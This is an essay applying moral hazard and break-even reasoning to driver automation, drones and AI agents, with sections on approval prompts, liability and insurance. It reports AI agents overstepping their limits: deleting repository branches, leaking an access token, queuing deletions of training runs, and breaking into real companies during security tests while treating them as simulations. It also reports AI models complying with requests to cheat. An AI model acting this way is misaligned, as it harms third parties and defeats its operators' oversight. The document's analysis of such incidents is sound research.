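Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, examined how drivers behave while using it. In the first, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 29 volunteers drove for a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat when the system was on. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they were distracted for 30% of the time they used it, which the researchers called "exceedingly high".

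In the second study, 14 people drove more than 19,300 kilometres with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, according to CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. That is about one warning every five kilometres. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and many learned how long they could ignore the road before the next warning.

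The best evidence for trust is that drivers' disengagement grew with experience. In an earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. Crashing the car would have cost about the same throughout that month, so cheap losses don't explain the increase. But some of the Volvo drivers in the later study were distracted from the beginning, so experience can't be the whole explanation.

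Drivers also choose when to switch these systems on. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) put people in a driving simulator with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Participants used it less in complex traffic, but doing mental arithmetic made no significant difference to their use. In the model from *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025), drivers likewise multitask more when conditions allow, though how well they adapt depends on how certain they are about what is coming. If people save automation for easy roads, some of their distraction while using it is due to the roads rather than the automation.

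Boredom is a third explanation. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on alerting drivers through vibration, cites a review that lists monotony and the passivity of supervision among the reasons drivers turn to other tasks. A bored driver may know that the car could fail and still be unable to watch an empty road for an hour.

Drivers who use automation bear some of the danger themselves. In one simulator experiment that Vrolix describes, four of 12 drivers hit the vehicle ahead when their cruise control failed. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla drove under a trailer on Autopilot. According to Scientific American, Tesla said that Autopilot had not detected the trailer and that Brown had not noticed it either.

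### NASA's two types of moral hazard

The NASA engineers Morris and colleagues distinguish two types of moral hazard. They illustrate one, in which an owner or seller shifts risk to another party, with a student called Billy who buys a drone to film a parade. The seller hides the fact that the drone often loses its navigation, and it lands on a flute player's head. The engineers would not call it moral hazard if the seller had disclosed the fault and sold the drone "as is", because Billy would then have accepted the risk, although the flute player would not have. If Billy had known about the fault and flown anyway because any injury would be to somebody else, that would be moral hazard in the strict sense, even with nobody deceived. An operator that sends a cheap drone over a village could be in that position, since it may know exactly how often the drone crashes.

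Their examples of people shifting risk to a machine include a driver in Arizona who illegally went around a Waymo self-driving car because it had waited too long at a junction. A machine has nothing to lose, so it cannot take over a risk as an insurer does. The driver was apparently counting on the car's caution to prevent a crash that would still have hurt people. The engineers suggest making such cars less cautious, or having them occasionally do something safe but unexpected, which makes sense only if overconfidence is the problem.

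### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, had spent 36% of the trip watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid killing her. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", in which people stop monitoring a machine because they regard it as reliable.

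Morris and colleagues reject the diagnosis of complacency because they think it implies that the driver cared more about television than about people's lives. They suggest that the car had worked so well, and she had so rarely needed to intervene, that she felt safe leaving the risk to it, which they call a moral hazard. But by the definition they quote, complacency means paying too little attention to a machine that seems reliable. That implies nothing about how much she valued a pedestrian's life, so their explanation is largely the same as complacency.

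Moral hazard in the strict sense is possible, since a car that hits a pedestrian endangers the pedestrian far more than anyone inside. But the driver could have been hurt too if the car had hit a truck, and the law can hold a supervising driver responsible even when the car is in control. In the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, the technologist Joichi Ito calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Someone who expected a crash would have had good reason to look up, so complacency or boredom seems likelier than indifference.

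The engineers' evidence is one driver on one trip, and boredom also grows as a trip goes on. Studies of many safety drivers could do better:

- **Information and penalties.** Showing complacent drivers how often the car fails should make them watch the road, while a heavier penalty should work better on drivers who already know the odds.
- **Who is in danger.** Moral hazard predicts that drivers look up more for trucks, which could hurt them, than for pedestrians. A driver who simply trusts the car should neglect both.
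- **Past performance.** Complacency should grow with hours of trouble-free driving and shrink after a fault. Boredom should respond more to an empty road or to having something to do.

The IIHS volunteers were distracted in the cars even though a crash could have killed them, so moral hazard isn't needed to explain why a safety driver would look away.

Moral hazard is a more serious possibility for Uber, the car's operator. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. This was moral hazard if its managers knew how often people had to intervene and accepted the danger because pedestrians would bear most of it, but misplaced trust if they believed the cars no longer needed a second person. Uber's internal estimates of the failure rate would help to settle which it was, but the driver's phone records would not.

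### What each explanation predicts

Operators would use a more reliable machine more often under either explanation, so the number of deployments cannot show which is right. The precautions they take and the actual chances of failure they accept are better evidence.

| What changes | If trust drives risk-taking | If cheap losses drive it |
|---|---|---|
| The record improves but the price stays the same | Fewer precautions | Little change |
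| The price falls but the record stays poor | Little change | Fewer precautions |
| A machine fails visibly and is free to replace | More caution, at least for a while | Little change |
| Operators learn that failures are commoner than they thought | More caution | Little change if the loss is still trivial |

Ukraine's use of small drones fits the cheap-losses explanation. Units lose thousands of them a month and keep sending more, which they would be unlikely to do if they relied on each one to survive. The drone-landing experiment fits the trust explanation, because people flew more recklessly with an automated assistant even though it did not reduce what they lost in a crash.

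Other cases don't fit either explanation well. American commanders kept flying Reapers over Iran as losses mounted. They can't have trusted the aircraft to return, and replacements were expensive or unavailable. The absence of a crew and the value of the missions explain the decision better. At Nogales, the border agency kept flying a drone whose controls had frozen 16 times. That looks like indifference to a poor record, but the staff may also have come to think freezes were harmless because earlier ones had ended safely.

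When a machine is both cheap and usually reliable, as an AI agent may be for a user who has stopped checking each step, trust and cheap losses would both lead to more risk-taking. An experiment could separate them by paying people to fly simulated drones and independently varying whether a crash costs the pilot $1 or $20 and whether the drone has a good or bad record. If pilots took more chances with the unreliable $1 drone than with the reliable $20 one, the cost of a crash would matter more than trust, at least at those amounts. Taking some of that cost out of a stranger's pay would then show how much of the risk-taking was moral hazard.

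## How far the argument applies to frontier AI agents

In the break-even model, an AI agent is the extreme case of a system that is inexpensive to replace. But the cost of replacing a copy excludes the damage a working agent can do to anything it has access to.

### What an agent's failure costs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a log of its own agents' mistakes, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some examples. One agent deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. In each case, replacing the agent with a fresh copy would have cost almost nothing, but it would not have repaired any damage.

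How much an operator can lose therefore depends on whose property the agent can reach. Suppose a task is worth $500 to the operator, running a copy costs $5, and a failure does $50,000 of damage to a database. If the operator bears a tenth of any harm to others, the damage costs it $50,000 when it owns the database and $5,000 when someone else does.

| What the agent can damage | Operator's limit | Limit counting everyone |
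|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside a sandbox | over 100% | over 100% |
| The operator's own database | 1% | 1% |
| Someone else's database | 10% | 1% |

A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from real systems, so the operator can throw away whatever an agent does inside it. The agent is expendable there, and it makes sense to run it until it succeeds. An operator whose own database is exposed has good reason to be careful, even though another copy of the agent costs almost nothing. The risk an operator will accept differs from the risk that is reasonable for everyone affected only when the database belongs to someone else.

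Operators can reduce these losses by making an agent's actions reversible, but this is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely:

- The system has a full record of how things stood before.
- Whoever wants to restore that state can do so without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

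An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender later deletes it. Other people's work can also prevent an action from meeting the condition. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, they wiped out that person's edits.

They also rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115, or 57%, in the least reversible class. These draft ratings may be optimistic. When Sufi re-rated a sample with an AI's help, about half of the 148 new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 of the other 73 were more pessimistic.

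A user can lose money even when the safety system works. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's entire bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor rightly stops the deal. The user loses the deposit without being asked whether they would rather hand over the documents.

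Bhatia and Neuman also suspect that developers become less careful when mistakes are easy to reverse. Constant requests for permission annoy users, so a developer whose system can quietly undo mistakes may let the agent act on weaker guesses about what the user wants. The developer gets a smoother product, while others pay for the computing and bear the added risk. Bhatia and Neuman propose counting every reversal against the agent's reputation, even if no damage remains. They call the moral hazard a hypothesis and have not measured it.

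Agents can also repeat a mistake quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares an agent that orders supplies with a clerk. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but an agent may place forty before anyone looks. If each bad order costs outsiders $200, then H is $8,000, and an operator who counts only one bad order will underestimate H fortyfold. The vendor, its rivals and the manufacturer may all be affected, though none of them agreed to let the agent order anything.

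These outsiders may never learn what happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identifies clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examines, but the people affected rarely got notice or a way to challenge what the agent did. Someone who doesn't know that an agent caused their loss can't ask its operator to pay, which keeps the operator's share of the harm low.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are not expendable in the way a running copy is. A developer can restore deleted weights from a backup but can't undo a theft. A thief could keep running as many copies as it liked without the developer's safeguards. An agent that works inside a developer's own systems may therefore put at risk something worth far more than a Reaper. Even without a theft, the losses could be large. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an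 internal session in which an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors, before an automatic check stopped it.

Some philosophers dispute that anyone may treat AI systems as expendable. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and their co-authors argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will matter morally for some other reason. Such a system could be a third party, since it did not choose to be deployed, and H would then include any harm it suffered. It is less clear that ending a copy would harm it, because the weights survive and the developer can start another copy.

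### How users hand over control

In February, Anthropic (2026) published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models, including interactions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch on auto-approval to let it act without asking.

New users ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, and experienced users ran more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

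That is a reasonable reading, but people also interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds or want a different result. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. The comparison is between people who had used the product for different lengths of time, so if cautious users tended to give up on it, the long-term users would look bolder even if nobody had changed.

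Both groups had almost nothing to lose if a copy was lost, so expendability can't explain the difference between them. It could help explain why auto-approval was fairly common even among beginners, but the increase in auto-approval with experience must have another cause, such as trust, convenience or fatigue.

The same applies to how long people let the agent work alone. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of the increase. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

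The February study also contains the best evidence that people deploy agents cautiously. Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That decline is consistent with caution, because a careful operator would also supervise less as an agent improved.

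These figures are reassuring about the typical action but not about every deployment. The sample contained about 8,000 actions that seemed irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so most agents would take none and a few would take many. Anthropic could not follow these agents from one action to the next, so it could not say how the irreversible actions were distributed among them. People were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, partly because it is impractical to approve every step of a long job.

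### What approval prompts show

By August, Anthropic had decided that asking users for permission was not working well. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. The company made "auto mode" the default for most of its subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

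The 97% approval rate does not by itself show whether people read the requests. If only three requests in a hundred deserved a refusal, someone who read every one perfectly would also approve 97%. To test whether people were reading them, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding job. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run.

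The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked it in 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through only six that they caught. Both missed the command in 110 cases.

Fatigue seems to explain part of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, although the consequences of failure had not changed. But even early on, before fatigue could build up, they failed to block most of the dangerous commands.

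The setting may be one reason, since the testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were in a study. They could reasonably have thought that nothing they approved would matter. The experiment may therefore have unintentionally measured how people behave when everything they are working with is disposable. Researchers could test this by telling half the testers that a mistake would destroy their own saved work or cut their pay, then checking whether they caught more problems than the other half.

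Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each. Harm counted as serious if it was at least on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Since users chose their own settings, the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also leave out sessions that the safety systems did not flag. If those systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have appeared in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. The real flagging rates may have been equal, but the comparison does not include them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in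 the result, because agents that stop less often get more done. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

The automatic check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off using the check. The company still advises people to check important changes to live systems themselves.

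Neither of Anthropic's data sets shows why people approve so much. They may trust the agent, want to save time, be tired of clicking, or not care what happens to the systems involved, and any of these would produce high approval rates and more auto-approval. But when Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time, which counts against general indifference. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and a bad one wastes the user's own time, so people may check most carefully when they have something to lose themselves.

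### Whether people are more careful when mistakes are permanent

If users respond to the cost of failure, they should give an agent more freedom where mistakes are easy to reverse. Most say that they do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions:

| Answer | Share |
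|---|---|
| More likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Less likely to let an agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never give access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never give full administrator access | 56.1% |
| Would never allow deletion | 23.4% |

The first answer fits sensible substitution, because a mistake inside an isolated environment harms nobody. The others are mostly about protecting the user's or an employer's files and data, so they are weak evidence of how careful the same people would be with a stranger's system.

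People may also be less careful than they report. Nearly half the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but testers missed six out of seven dangerous commands. A third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that checking defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Some could write rules in advance about what the agent might do, and for most rules they chose to have the agent ask them at the time. Participants then approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. The rule writers seem to have overestimated how alert they would be later.

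Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo may not reduce how often users are interrupted. When Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a cruder rule that required approval before any change. The reversibility rule did catch more of the harmful actions in a small set of attacks.

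Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, compared tasks that differed in how easily a mistake could be reversed. Twenty computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday jobs, such as finding a payment deadline and emailing a professor. They trusted the agent least with the email (3.1 out of 5), and their wish to approve the action first was also strongest for that task (4.65). They did not react the same way to a higher-stakes task, in which the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit.

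Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students worried about irreversible actions that other people could see. The researchers had also classed the assignment task as irreversible, but in that task the agent only gave advice, and the student could still check the file before submitting it. The email task differed from the others in several ways, including the risk of embarrassment in front of a professor. A cleaner test would have the agent send the same email with and without a ten-minute period in which the student could cancel it.

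*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found a similar pattern with household robots. People wanted more control over a robot as its task became riskier. Among those who stressed that a task was low risk, over 90% ranked first either a fully autonomous robot or one they had programmed themselves.

These studies vary the task but not the cost of replacing the machine. That cost is hard to vary for AI agents because copies are almost free, but it rises with the length of the job. An agent that fails after 30 hours has wasted 30 hours of computing and may have caused its user to miss a deadline. Researchers could charge users $1 or $100 for each failed run, keep the possible harm to others the same, and see whether the higher charge made users supervise the agent more closely.

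### Whether delegating to AI loosens people's conduct

Some users may find it easier to let a machine do things to other people that they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the basic task, people rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point they reported. Always reporting a six would earn them about 25 cents more, on average, than telling the truth.

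Some participants reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report for them. The machine's instructions took different forms:

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By giving the machine an exact rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

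The machine was equally expendable in all three delegated versions, so its expendability can't explain why honesty fell from 75% to 15%. Köbis and colleagues attribute the fall to vague instructions, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. The smaller drop from 95% to 75% surprised them, and it suggests that delegating to a machine may make people slightly less honest even when they have to state the lie explicitly.

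People usually give today's agents instructions in ordinary language. When participants did this, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But about half of the human agents refused an instruction to cheat fully, although obeying would have earned them money, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. Replacing human agents with AI could therefore almost double the amount of cheating, even if people asked for it no more than before. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often.

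In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in the decision, even though this took much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Generous people chose ChatGPT more often than selfish ones, so it's unlikely that the gifts were smaller just because selfish people had chosen it. This suggests that some people were looking for a way to keep more money without feeling guilty.

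Using an AI system may not help someone escape blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome if the human's partner was an AI system than if it was another person. Delegating to an AI system may therefore make someone feel less guilty without protecting their reputation.

The evidence on whether delegating to machines worsens behaviour is mixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, predicts that dishonesty will probably increase as people use more artificial delegates. But Celso de Melo and his colleagues reported in 2019 that people who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more than people who made each choice as they went along. Planning ahead may encourage people to think about what is fair, while a vague instruction lets them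 avoid thinking about it.

These experiments concern lying and sharing, not accidents. Participants who turned the dial to profit wanted the result, whereas users who leave an agent unsupervised usually do not want it to break anything. The findings therefore apply most directly to users who know that a vague order, such as "get this done by tonight", may lead an agent to break rules.

### Security tests that reached real companies

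Developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, because criminals might use them to do so. They normally run these tests in sealed environments with imaginary targets and switch off the safeguards that would otherwise stop the model. In 2026, some of these tests reached real companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the environment connected. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

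The operators accepted a high chance that the models would behave dangerously because they thought the setting was disposable. Accepting that chance would have been right in a sealed environment, where a model that attacks an imaginary company harms nobody and the developer learns something useful. The operators' mistake was to assume that H was zero.

The first three incidents involved six test runs, and Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of runs that might have reached the internet, so roughly one run in 23,500 went wrong. If each bad run had done $1 million of harm, a figure invented for illustration, the expected harm per run would have been about $43, and most of the tests would still have been worth running. But a check that prevented all six bad runs would have been worth $6 million to everyone together, and only $600,000 to an operator that bore a tenth of the harm.

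Still, the failure seems closer to misplaced trust than to moral hazard, because Anthropic believed that outsiders faced no risk. It trusted the environment too much, rather than the model. Better information would have fixed the problem without changing who bore the harm. Expendability may have helped the mistake last, since Anthropic would probably have noticed sooner if its own systems had been under attack. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours, and the earliest incident happened in January but did not come to light until August.

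Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a different kind of incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, again without the usual safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute knew that the setting was not sealed, so it could not have thought that H was zero, though it may have had good reasons to accept the risk, such as making the test realistic.

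The belief that a setting is disposable can affect the agent as well as its operator. In the incidents, the models' written reasoning often described real systems as part of a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated repeat, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Another model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. An operator therefore can't count on an agent to notice that a supposedly disposable setting is real.

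Anthropic has since tightened its test environments, added monitoring and set stricter requirements for outside partners. By then, its reputation was at stake and it had told everyone affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends sandboxing to limit how far an agent can affect the world. The incidents suggest that operators should test the sandbox as carefully as the agent, since an unchecked sandbox gives them a reason to drop their other precautions.

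### Competition

An operator may also take risks because its rivals might get ahead. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, gave its leading AI projects six months to produce a first demonstration. It gave the armed services and commands 30 days to choose at least three more projects to follow quickly. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) An article in Inkstick quotes the same words and objects that the strategy measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability.

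That sentence is about the harm from delay, not the loss of a machine. In the break-even model, competition raises B because the operator gains an advantage or avoids falling behind. A higher B raises the limit for every kind of system, including crewed aircraft. A government that feared losing a race might also accept more risk with expensive systems that it could not replace.

Competition can by itself create a gap between the operator's limit and the social limit. Suppose that $300 of the $500 task at the start of this section is business taken from a rival. The operator still gains $500, but everyone together gains only $200. With someone else's database at risk, the operator's limit stays at 10%, while the social limit falls from 1% to 0.4%. Even an operator that paid for all the damage would accept more than twice the social limit.

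Developers describe similar pressures. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people who build AI agents at IBM. They prioritized risks to the product's performance, its users' trust or the company's obligations over wider harms, such as lost jobs. Twenty-two said safeguards added engineering work, ten said safeguards competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned a lack of time. One said regulatory concerns were "not really my concern".

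The same developers also limited what their agents could do. Some required a person to confirm risky actions, some restricted which tools an agent could use, and one designed an agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone". Lee and colleagues point out that these precautions make an agent less useful because they limit the independence customers pay for. None of the pressures the developers described depends on copies being cheap, so a company in a hurry would skimp on safeguards even if each failed copy were very expensive.

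Comparing how one company treats different systems could help separate competition from moral hazard. Moral hazard gives a company a reason to guard its own systems more closely than its customers' systems. Competition alone gives it little reason to do so, because rivals put pressure on all of its work. Anthropic's auto mode does fairly well on this test, because Anthropic made the same automatic check the default for its own staff. Its engineers therefore run much the same risk with the company's systems as its customers run with theirs. Other people whose systems an agent might reach by mistake had no say in whether Anthropic or its customers accepted that risk.

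## Whether liability and insurance can restore an operator's caution

An operator with nothing of its own to lose may still have to pay for harm its machine does to others. In the break-even model's first example, an AI agent's operator stood to gain $3 million, bore a tenth of a possible $10 million in harm, and had a limit of 300%. If courts made it pay for all the harm, s would be 1 and its limit would fall to 30%, the same as the social limit. Precautions would also become ten times as valuable to the operator, even though replacing the agent would cost the same as before.

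Raising s to 1 is difficult. Suppose half the victims find out that an agent harmed them, half of those can prove who was responsible, and courts award them 40% of their loss. The operator then pays a tenth of the harm on average. Courts could make up for the missing cases by ordering operators to pay four times the harm in each case that succeeds, but only if the operators have the money.

### Operators that cannot pay

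Lawyers call people or companies "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. As *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains, someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they lose everything either way.

Suppose the agent's operator owns only $2 million. A court would hold it liable for the full $10 million, but it can lose only what it owns, and it stands to gain $3 million by deploying. The highest chance of failure it would accept works out to 150%, so it deploys however likely failure is. At a 90% chance of failure, it has an expected gain of $1.2 million, while third parties have an expected loss of $7.2 million that nobody will repay.

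This assumes that the court can't reach the $3 million, perhaps because the owners have already paid it to themselves. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that a gain victims can still collect adds to what the injurer could lose. If the court could reach the $3 million, the operator would risk $5 million and its limit would be 60%, still twice the social limit. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to pay out its profits quickly, or to run its agents through a subsidiary that owns very little.

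The largest AI developers could probably pay the damages from ordinary accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability. But a two-person company can rent much the same model as a bank, and the company may have almost no assets to pay damages with.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under a negligence rule, an operator pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for applying strict liability to frontier AI, as the law already does to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

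Shavell shows that when an operator cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, a negligence rule can make it more careful than strict liability does. Suppose a test costs $150,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 20% to 15%. The test reduces expected harm by $500,000, so it is worth running. Under strict liability, an operator with $2 million can lose no more than that, so the test saves it only 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, and it skips the test. Under negligence, if courts regard the test as reasonable care, an operator that runs it is not liable for an accident. Running the test then saves the operator 20% of $2 million, or $400,000, so it runs the test.

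But a careful operator then pays for none of the remaining harm and would deploy even if the test left a 50% chance of failure. This matters for agents because testing may never make them safe. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

The best objection to strict liability is that operators pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit. If the deployment also prevented $5 million of harm to strangers, the social limit would rise to 80%, but a fully liable operator would still stop at 30%. Strict liability also does little for victims who can't show that an agent caused their loss.

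### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts sometimes order a defendant to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes using them to address disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. After a smaller, related accident, the court would also charge the developer for having risked the larger disaster.

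Suppose a deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that does $10 million of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, but a developer that could pay at most $20 billion would pay only $2 million of that on average. To charge the developer for the remaining $98 million, a court would have to add $9.8 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

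That is 980 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and Weil acknowledges in a summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law greatly limits punitive damages. A court setting the award would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $980 million.

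A more basic objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents that trigger the damages without making a disaster any less likely. Weil accepts this objection in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he would tie each award to how much preventing that kind of accident also reduces the risk of disaster. He also concedes that his scheme deters large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, likelier ones, so it would do little about a disaster that came without warning.

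### Compulsory insurance, deductibles and bonds

A legislature could make the operator buy insurance for the full $10 million. If the insurer charges a fair price for the actual risk, the premium is $2 million at a 20% chance of failure and $4 million at 40%. The $4 million premium is more than the deployment is worth. The operator again accepts at most a 30% chance of failure, although it owns only $2 million.

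Shavell objects that some operators can't afford the premium even when the deployment is worthwhile. At a 25% chance of failure, this operator would need $2.5 million to pay it. A company might borrow against its expected profit, but a charity whose work brings in no money could not.

Fair pricing also requires the insurer to know the risk. Suppose it can't tell careful operators from careless ones and charges them all $1 million, the right price for a 10% chance of failure. This brings back moral hazard, because an operator pays the same whether or not it tests its agent, and the insurer bears the cost of its carelessness. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance of this kind leads operators to take no care, whereas most would take some without insurance.

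The table compares the arrangements for an operator with $2 million, assuming that a court can't reach the operator's $3 million gain and that the operator can borrow what it needs.

| Arrangement | Operator's limit | Value to the operator of cutting the chance of failure by one point |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | over 100% | $20,000 |
| Full insurance, priced on the operator's own risk | 30% | $100,000 |
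| Full insurance at a flat $1m | over 100% | nothing |
| Insurance at a flat $0.9m, with a $1m deductible | over 100% | $10,000 |
| Bond of $10m | 30% | $100,000 |

A deductible restores some caution, but it can't usefully exceed what the operator has left after paying the premium. In this example, a deductible alone can't make the operator as careful as it would have been without insurance.

A bond is money that the operator sets aside before deploying and gets back if nothing goes wrong. Until then, the owners can't spend or hide it. Shavell's objection to requiring a minimum level of assets applies to bonds too. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of about $100,000. A $2 million requirement would exclude owners who could easily pay the $100,000. An operator could borrow the money for a bond, but the lender would then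 bear much of the risk. Like an insurer, the lender would have to monitor the operator or price the risk.

### Whether insurers can judge the risk

Trout says insurance reduces harm overall when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. Insurers can set deductibles, monitor policyholders, refuse to cover careless ones and reject claims from those who break the terms. Trout also cites critics who found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though it did not fund the research.

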